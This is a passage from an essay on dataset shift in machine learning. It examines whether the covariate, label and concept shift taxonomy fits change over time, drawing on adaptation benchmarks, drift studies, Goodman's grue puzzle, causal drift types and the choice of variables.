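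Cai and Ye use the taxonomy to define temporal shift. They write covariate shift as a change in the feature space, 𝒳_t ≠ 𝒳_t′, and label shift as a change in the label space, 𝒴_t ≠ 𝒴_t′. In the standard definitions, both spaces stay the same and the probabilities change. Taken literally, their definition would exclude a rise in the clinic's fever rate from 30% to 60%, because "fever" and "no fever" are still the only possible inputs. They probably meant that the distributions change. They also write that the three shifts occur concurrently, but their formula requires only one.

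### Adapting to a stream of images

The best evidence that the kind of shift matters comes from Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*. They adapted image classifiers to later data without new labels, under two conditions. In the first, which they call covariate shift, each batch contained the classes in roughly equal numbers. In the second, which they call covariate shift with label shift, they sorted the images by class, so a batch might contain only one or two.

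The table gives accuracy on school portraits (Yearbook), search results for products and vehicles (EVIS), and satellite images of land use (FMoW-Time), with the balanced condition first and the sorted one second:

| Method | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.3% / 81.3% | 56.6% / 56.6% | 68.9% / 68.9% |
| Batch normalisation | 84.5% / 70.5% | 45.7% / 14.5% | 67.6% / 10.1% |
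| LAME | 81.6% / 82.7% | 56.7% / 69.4% | 68.3% / 83.1% |
| STAD | 85.5% / 84.5% | 56.7% / 62.1% | 68.9% / 86.3% |

Batch normalisation replaces the averages stored during training with those of the current batch. If a batch contains only one class, subtracting the batch average removes much of what distinguishes that class from the others. Four other methods that adapt the network's features failed in the same way. LAME and STAD change only the last step of classification. STAD, proposed by Schirmer and colleagues, keeps a typical point for each class and moves it as new images arrive.

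Here a developer could have predicted from the kind of shift that batch normalisation would fail on sorted images. But the kind of shift doesn't explain why, in the balanced condition, the same method gained three points on Yearbook and lost eleven on EVIS. Schirmer and colleagues also did not test whether P(y|x) had stayed the same, as covariate shift requires.

The sorted condition is also an unusual kind of label shift, because sorting changes the class frequencies in each batch but not over the whole test period. Sorting mainly makes successive images depend on one another, which a method can exploit because an image's neighbours are a clue to its class. That is probably why STAD classified the sorted satellite images much better than the balanced ones. STAD also relies on the order of the batches. On balanced Yearbook data, its accuracy fell from 85.5% to 61.0% when it found the typical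 points afresh for each batch instead of starting from the previous points.

### Does the type of network matter?

In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) asked whether the performance of some neural networks declines less over time than that of others. They trained each network on all data up to a given date, tested it on every period, and repeated this for successive dates. The tasks were to identify the sex of pupils in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 2013, predict the star rating of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, and sort scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven categories.

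On the portraits, a convolutional network, which builds its features from small regions of the image, was 92.8% accurate in the period where its training data ended and about 79% accurate in later periods. A simple network with no built-in spatial structure fell from 69.3% to 62.3%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a network accurate in its own period are the first to go out of date. They advise developers to consider how long a model has to last before retraining, as well as its initial accuracy.

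The figures support this advice less clearly than it may seem. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the simple network had less accuracy above chance to lose. It lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, while the convolutional network lost 32% and remained far more accurate in later periods. On the Amazon reviews, the networks that read words in order declined the most but still had a slightly lower average error on later reviews (about 0.82) than a network that ignores word order (about 0.84). However, Holzinger and Colletti find that this lead disappears over the longest gaps.

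They attribute covariate and concept shift to the portraits and reviews, and label and covariate shift to the papers, but they don't measure any of them. On the papers, the types of network they trained hardly differed, each losing about three points. Their explanation is that all the text models used word representations from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that already contained most of the information needed to recognise a paper's topic. The similar losses therefore need not mean that the choice of network matters only under concept shift. DeBERTa-v3, another pretrained language model, aged best on the reviews and second worst on the papers. Neither its design nor the supposed kind of shift would have predicted both results.

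RoBERTa's training data also complicates the comparison over time. A classifier trained on papers up to 2010 still had some information about later years, because it used word representations that RoBERTa had learned partly from later text. Papers from the 2020s, however, were written after RoBERTa's training cutoff. The average losses combine both cases, so they don't show how much a language model's performance declines after its cutoff, or whether the decline comes from new topics, a different mix of categories or words that have changed meaning.

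### New words for old topics

*Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026), by Liu, Han and Huang, is about changes in vocabulary. They trained classifiers on the earliest documents in three collections and tested them on later ones. The table gives the sample F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each document and then averages over all documents. KARITA is their method for adapting the old model without new labels.

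| Documents | Old model, old documents | Old model, later documents | Old model with KARITA, later documents | New model, later documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital discharge summaries, 2008–2019 | 55.4 | 47.4 | 60.2 | 62.1 |
| European Union laws, 1958–2016 | 80.9 | 63.7 | 73.1 | 85.7 |
| Computer science abstracts, 1991–2025 | 60.6 | 43.4 | 62.6 | 75.0 |

The old models lost 8 points on the hospital summaries and 17 on each of the other collections. Models trained on later documents did well on those documents, so the old models did not lose points simply because the later documents were harder. The hospital switched to new diagnosis codes during this time, so part of the 8-point loss may come from the change in labels.

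KARITA checks each new document for three signs of change: an uncertain prediction, features far from those of the old documents, and technical terms that were rare in the old documents. It then finds old documents similar to the flagged ones, replaces some of their terms with synonyms and trains the model on the result.

Unusual features were only weakly related to unusual terms. If two signs each flag a tenth of the documents, both would flag the same document 1% of the time by chance. Unusual features and unusual terms overlapped in 0.4% of the hospital summaries and 1.5% of the documents in the other two collections. A monitor that measures only how far new documents are from old ones in the network's features would therefore miss most documents with unfamiliar terms.

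When Liu and colleagues selected documents by their features alone, the scores were lower than with random selection: 63.0 compared with 71.4 on the laws, and 49.6 compared with 56.6 on the abstracts. The number of documents may explain part of this difference, because a single sign selects fewer of them than all three together.

A new term for an old topic resembles a change of measurement, which the three-part taxonomy leaves out. Replacing the term with a synonym is like adjusting incomes for inflation, but the synonyms added only 0.6 to 2.3 points. Choosing similar old documents mattered more for the laws and the abstracts, where choosing dissimilar ones lowered the score by 6 and 10 points respectively. Choosing similar documents works much like importance weighting, so an assumption of covariate shift would have been partly right. On the hospital summaries, even training on dissimilar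 documents raised the score from 47.4 to 58.1, which suggests that much of the improvement there came from the additional training.

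## How the classification depends on the variables chosen

The kind of shift, and sometimes whether there is a shift at all, depends on the variables that describe the data. For example, a new term for an old topic is an unfamiliar input for a model that works with words, but not for one that works with topics. A defender of the taxonomy can therefore reply that the examples of new instruments, columns and labels all fit it once we describe the data differently.

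### One larger space for all the records

The defence has three premises:

1. Any old and new feature spaces fit into one larger space, and so do any old and new label spaces. A lender's table can have columns for both income and rent, with blanks where nobody asked, and a clinic's list of labels can contain "flu", "flu A" and "flu B".
2. The old and new records each have a joint distribution over this larger space, so every change over time is a difference between joint distributions.
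3. Dataset shift is any difference between the training and deployment joint distributions.

It follows that no change over time falls outside dataset shift.

The premise most open to doubt is that the records have a distribution at all. In *Projection and Projectability*, a chapter in the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Corfield asks whether Tolstoy's writings come from a probability distribution. A statistical model of his prose could help show whether he wrote a newly discovered work, even if no "true" distribution exists. But this doubt applies to all of statistical learning, and Corfield notes that even people who regard probabilities as degrees of belief can restate the problem of dataset shift. They would treat the order of the records within each dataset as irrelevant, but would not treat the two datasets as interchangeable.

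The defence works whether or not the distribution includes the date. Some researchers go further than premise 2 and include it. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls the result the "holistic distribution" of data and time. Butler and colleagues prefer to number the environments, such as before and after COVID-19, without giving the numbers probabilities.

We can accept the conclusion, but knowing that something is dataset shift doesn't help anyone correct for it. The named kinds of shift help only if one factor stays fixed and, for most corrections, the old and new data overlap. Whether these conditions hold depends on how we build the larger space.

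Suppose the clinic's nurses judged fever by touch when the original figures were collected, and now use a thermometer. The patients haven't changed and 31% still have flu, but the nurses now record a fever in 40% of all patients instead of 30%. Flu is now present in 70% of the patients recorded as having a fever and 5% of the others.

| Description of fever | Do old and new inputs overlap? | P(flu\|x) | Kind of shift |
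|---|---|---|---|
| **One column for both methods** | Yes | Falls from 80% to 70% with a fever, and from 10% to 5% without | Concept shift |
| **One column per method, with blanks** | No | Never comparable | Covariate shift, but only trivially |
| **Each patient's true temperature** | Yes | Same | None |

With separate columns, as with the lender's income and rent, no input occurs in both periods. The change then meets the definition of covariate shift only because there is no input for which P(y\|x) could differ. Using the true temperature as the input would remove the shift, but nobody recorded it for the old patients.

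The same problem arises with labels. If "flu", "flu A" and "flu B" are separate labels, splitting flu into its types lowers P("flu"\|fever) from 80% to zero, which looks like an extreme concept shift. The clinic knows that types A and B together make up flu, but neither distribution includes this fact, so someone who kept only the two distributions would lose the most useful information about the change.

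### The date as an input

Corfield observes that all learning faces covariate shift if we define "input" broadly enough, because the time and place of an observation can be inputs too. Write P(y\|x, t) for the relation between inputs and label at time t. However much this relation changes over the years, P(y\|x, t) is a single function of x and t. Concept shift in x thus becomes covariate shift in (x, t):

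P_train(y\|x, t) = P_dep(y\|x, t) and P_train(x, t) ≠ P_dep(x, t)

Adding the date to the covariates always turns a change over time into covariate shift, and for that reason it achieves little. Every future date lies outside the training support, so the importance weights are zero for all old records and infinite for all new ones. Suppose the share of feverish patients with flu was 80%, 70%, 60% and 50% in four successive winters. Continuing the trend gives 40% for the fifth winter, repeating the last value gives 50%, and averaging gives 65%, but the old records are compatible with any figure from 0% to 100%.

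Prediction therefore needs an assumption about how the function continues, and a developer who picks a model often makes one without noticing. A straight line continues the trend, whereas a decision tree that splits on the date repeats the last value. A Gaussian process has an explicit setting for this, the length scale ℓ, which determines how quickly old evidence loses its relevance. In the simplest case, with a single earlier winter at 80% and a default guess of 50%, the forecast for d years later is

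50% + 30% × exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

For the next winter, a length scale of five years gives 79%, and one of about four months gives 50%, the same as with no old records. Corfield describes the extreme case, in which time is recorded only as a tag for "training" or "test". A model that treats differently tagged cases as far apart cannot learn anything from the training data.

Dates can still help make sense of old records. Souza and colleagues describe "temporal overlap", in which classes that are easy to separate at any one time seem to mix in data pooled across years. In their illustration, about half of each class appears to overlap with the other. Including the date removes this false overlap, but the developer still has to predict where the classes will move next.

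### Contexts that come back

Adding the context as an input works much better when the context recurs. Suppose 80% of feverish patients have flu in winter and 20% in summer, and 60% of last year's feverish patients came in winter. Over the whole year, 56% of feverish patients had flu. If the model's inputs omit the season, there will be concept shift next summer, when the share with flu falls to 20%. With the season as an input, only the mix of inputs changes, and the old records include plenty of summer patients. Among feverish patients, the weight is 1 / 0.40 = 2.5 for summer and zero for winter, and the weighted records give the correct 20%, provided next summer resembles the last.

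The season helps because it turns an endless series of dates into a few values that all occurred in training. Corfield describes the general task as finding a function f such that f(x) has nearly the same distribution in training and deployment. This condition is not enough, since a function that maps every input to a single point also satisfies it. P(y\|x) must also be about the same for all inputs that f maps to the same value. Replacing the date with the season is safe if all winters are similar, but not if flu accounts for fewer fevers each winter.

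*Learning from Data Streams* (2022) defines concept drift as unforeseeable change only, so hotter weather every summer is part of the concept. *Context-Aware Drift Detection* (2022) lets the user choose a context, such as time, lighting or weather, and looks only for changes that a new mix of contexts can't explain. If a clinic chose the season as the context, the usual rise in flu each January would not trigger an alarm. If it chose the exact date, no new record would share a context with an old one, and there would be nothing to compare.

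Souza and colleagues give the example of a trap that identifies mosquitoes by how they fly. One species, *Culex quinquefasciatus*, stops flying at dawn and starts again at dusk. Conditions change during the day, when the trap records almost nothing, so without timestamps the insects' behaviour would seem to change abruptly and for no reason.

The context is often hidden. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) assumes that a hidden context variable determines the distribution of the data, which makes every shift a change of context. One can always describe a shift this way, just as one can always add the date as a variable. The description helps a clinic only if the clinic can record or infer the context and has seen it before. A new illness doesn't meet the second condition, even if there is a perfect test for it.

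### Green and grue

Corfield connects dataset shift with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Every emerald examined so far is green, so we expect the next one to be green. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, but a grue emerald first examined after that date would be blue.

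| What happens after the date | Share of emeralds that are green | Share of emeralds that are grue |
|---|---|---|
| **New emeralds are green** | 100% before, 100% after | 100% before, 0% after |
| **New emeralds are blue** | 100% before, 0% after | 100% before, 100% after |

Suppose "grue" means green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue, and "bleen" means blue if examined before that date and otherwise green. If the input is "emerald" and the label is the colour, the same history is stable in one vocabulary, "green" and "blue" or "grue" and "bleen", and a concept shift in the other. Whether a colour word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one learned first, so the date doesn't show that "grue" is at fault. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before the date and otherwise bleen.

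Medical records contain real labels of this form. Butler and colleagues mention that the criteria for sepsis changed from Sepsis-2, based on signs of inflammation, to Sepsis-3, based on organ dysfunction. In a database with a single sepsis column, the meaning of "sepsis" changes when a hospital adopts the new criteria. They also note that COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so doctors recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome.

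### Reasons to prefer one description

Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched, meaning that people have long used it in predictions that turned out to be right. Corfield finds this incomplete. Leaves are green in May, June and July, but nobody expects them all to be green in November, however entrenched the word is. "Sepsis" is entrenched too. An invented term can also work well. Suppose an "emeraphire" is an emerald if examined before the date and a sapphire otherwise. Then it seems true that all emeraphires are grue.

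A developer can run a practical version of Goodman's test by training a model on the records up to each past year, predicting the next year, and comparing the results under each description. Over an inflationary decade, this test would favour real incomes over recorded ones. But it can only reject descriptions that have already failed. If two descriptions differ only after a future date, as "green" and "grue" do, they fit the past records equally well.

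Other replies appeal to what we know about the world. One is that emeralds form a natural kind, a category whose members share certain properties by necessity. Someone who sees an unknown animal suckling its young can conclude that it is a mammal and infer a great deal about its anatomy. But if the first 20 animals they see of the species all have a bald patch, they are more likely to suspect a local skin disease than a feature of the species. This reply may work for flu, but loan defaults hardly form a natural kind.

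*Gruesome Counterfactuals* (Warren, 2021) describes one of the most popular answers to the grue problem, which is based on counterfactuals. If nobody had examined a certain green emerald, it would still have been green, but it would not have been grue. We can likewise ask whether a patient would have received the same diagnosis a year later. Coding the same death certificates under two revisions of the coding scheme answers this kind of question directly.

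Corfield gives most weight to causes. We know of no way in which the date of an emerald's first examination could affect its colour, so we leave the date out. This knowledge comes from mineralogy and optics, not from the emerald records. We would be much less confident about leaving the date out if the records had the same numbers but meaningless column names.

### Choosing better variables

One response is to keep the three kinds and look for variables that make a shift disappear or turn it into a simpler one. The book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues lists this search among its recurring themes. In 2026, Holzinger and Colletti still used the three kinds to describe change over time.

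Dropping a variable can sometimes remove the shift. Corfield imagines a digit-recognition task in which the top left pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images, but has no bearing on which digit the image shows. Importance weighting would give training images a weight of ¼ if the pixel is dark and 4 if it is light, which would reduce 1,000 images to the equivalent of about 300. If the pixel is left out of the inputs, the shift disappears and no weighting is needed.

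In other cases a variable needs splitting. *But Where Do the Variables of My Causal Model Come From* describes studies that changed people's diets to test whether cholesterol causes heart disease and got contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which in this simplified account have opposite effects on heart disease. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart. The relation between cholesterol and heart disease becomes stable only when LDL and HDL are separate variables.

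The main objection is that the right variables may not be available. *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice* describes a "tyranny of availability", in which existing measurements and techniques limit what scientists can put in a model. Greene (2020) argues in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences* that proposed criteria for good variables are hard to apply in the social sciences, whose concepts are often contested. The stabilising variable is also much easier to find after a model has failed than before.

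Webb and colleagues keep the names but loosen their definitions. They call any change in P(x) covariate drift, and reserve "pure covariate drift" for cases where P(y\|x) stays fixed. A single event can then include both covariate drift and class drift, their term for a change in P(y\|x). This describes mixed changes better, but a developer can no longer infer from the general term that importance weighting is appropriate.

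### Modelling the causes of the change

Others would classify shifts by what changed in the process that produced the data. Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, distinguish five types. Suppose the clinic predicts flu from vaccination and fever, where vaccination affects flu and flu causes fever:

| Type of drift | What changes | Example in the clinic |
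|---|---|---|
| **Exogenous** | The distribution of a variable with no cause in the model | Fewer patients are vaccinated |
| **Endogenous** | How a variable depends on its causes | Flu causes fever less often |
| **Target** | The same, for the label itself | The vaccine protects less well |
| **Confounder** | The distribution of a common cause of an input and the label | More patients are old, which affects both vaccination and flu |
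| **Structural** | Which variables are causes of which | A new strain spreads through schools, so having children becomes a cause of flu |

They match exogenous drift with covariate shift and the other four with changes in P(y\|x). Their medical example of confounder drift shows why the extra detail is useful. Doctors give a treatment more often to severely ill patients, who are also less likely to recover. Suppose doctors treat 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones. With treatment, 50% of severe cases and 90% of mild cases recover. Without it, 40% and 80% do, so the treatment raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points in both groups.

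| Share of severe cases | Recovery among treated patients | Recovery among untreated patients |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 58% | 72% |
| **10%** | 78% | 79% |

When severe cases become rarer, P(recovery\|treatment) rises by 20 points. This is concept shift, even though the treatment works exactly as before. If the hospital records severity, the same change is covariate shift in the joint distribution of treatment and severity. Barboza and colleagues concede that, without a record of severity, observational data alone cannot show that the treatment's effect has stayed the same.

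Knowing the cause of a shift can also suggest the remedy. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Importance weighting hardly helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment and the readings need recalibrating. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* includes the remedy in its definition of an explanation, which is the change to the features that would have the same effect as going back in time.

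The new types don't solve every problem of the old ones. If the clinic records only flu and fever, flu has no cause in the model, so an epidemic is exogenous drift. But the epidemic changes P(flu\|fever), so it isn't covariate shift, the old type proposed as the match for exogenous drift. Flu is also the label, so the epidemic is arguably target drift as well. The line between structural and endogenous drift also depends on how one draws the model, because "having children" could have been included from the start as a cause whose effect was initially zero.

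Causal models also depend on the choice of variables. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, uses two particles on a line to show that whether an action changes only one variable depends on which other variables are in the description. Moving one particle by two centimetres changes only one of the two positions, but if we describe the particles by their midpoint and the distance between them, the same move changes both variables. Eberhardt (2016), in *Green and grue causal variables*, extends the result to a general class of linear models and says it suggests that there is no "correct" set of causal variables. Woodward (2015), in *The Problem of Variable Choice*, assumes that some choices are better than others and defends criteria for choosing. Butler and colleagues accept that causal graphs are often wrong or incomplete, but argue that even a rough one helps. The recalibration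 example supports this, since the developer needed only to know that the equipment differed.

### A change of task as a separate category

A third position is that some changes alter the task itself, and that calling them distribution shifts hides this. Butler and colleagues have a category of "definition-level shifts" for cases such as sepsis, alongside changes in the patients and changes in how hospitals select, treat and measure them. They don't claim the categories are exclusive or complete.

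*General Machine Learning Theory for Learning Under Variable Regimes* (Osmani, 2026) develops the idea formally. A regime includes the data a learner receives, how others judge its performance and the rules for what it must remember. Each regime has a protected core, the part of the evaluation that must survive for the problem to remain the same. A transition to a new regime is admissible only if it preserves this core. Osmani rejects the larger-space defence because repeatedly enlarging the task description would "conceal rather than resolve" the question of whether it is still the same task.

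The supporting argument is that a single fixed score can fail to preserve the rules about which transitions are allowed. For example, suppose a clinic's model must never stop recognising meningitis, and the clinic expresses this as a 10-point penalty for forgetting it. An update that forgets meningitis but gains 12 points elsewhere would count as an improvement. Osmani grants that one can build a fixed requirement like this into an ordinary learning problem by other means, but sees the real difficulty in requirements that depend on what the learner has committed to retaining from earlier regimes.

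Osmani also grants that a large enough description could include all these rules, but replies that this description would rebuild the theory's structure inside the larger space. A defender of the larger space can accept that and still dispute whether the rules should be treated separately. The proof doesn't settle this dispute, because it requires a faithful encoding to preserve the rules.

The theory is also hard to apply. Osmani acknowledges that checking whether a transition is admissible may be undecidable for rich classes of models, and users have to identify the protected core themselves. For example, when the clinic starts to require a laboratory test for flu, the task stays the same if the aim is to find patients who need an antiviral, but changes if the aim is to reproduce the doctor's diagnosis.

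A separate category for changes of definition does not remove the dependence on variables. Butler and colleagues mention the "Will Rogers" phenomenon, in which more sensitive tests move some cancer patients to a later stage although their health is the same. These patients are typically sicker than the rest of the early group but healthier than the late group, so average survival rises in both. This is a change of measurement if the stage is an input and a change of definition if it is the label. A developer could also use separate labels for stages found by the old and new tests. No label would then change its meaning, but the new set would replace the old. The practical case for the category is that it directs the developer to the new criteria and to patients classified under both systems, which more records classified under only one system could not replace.
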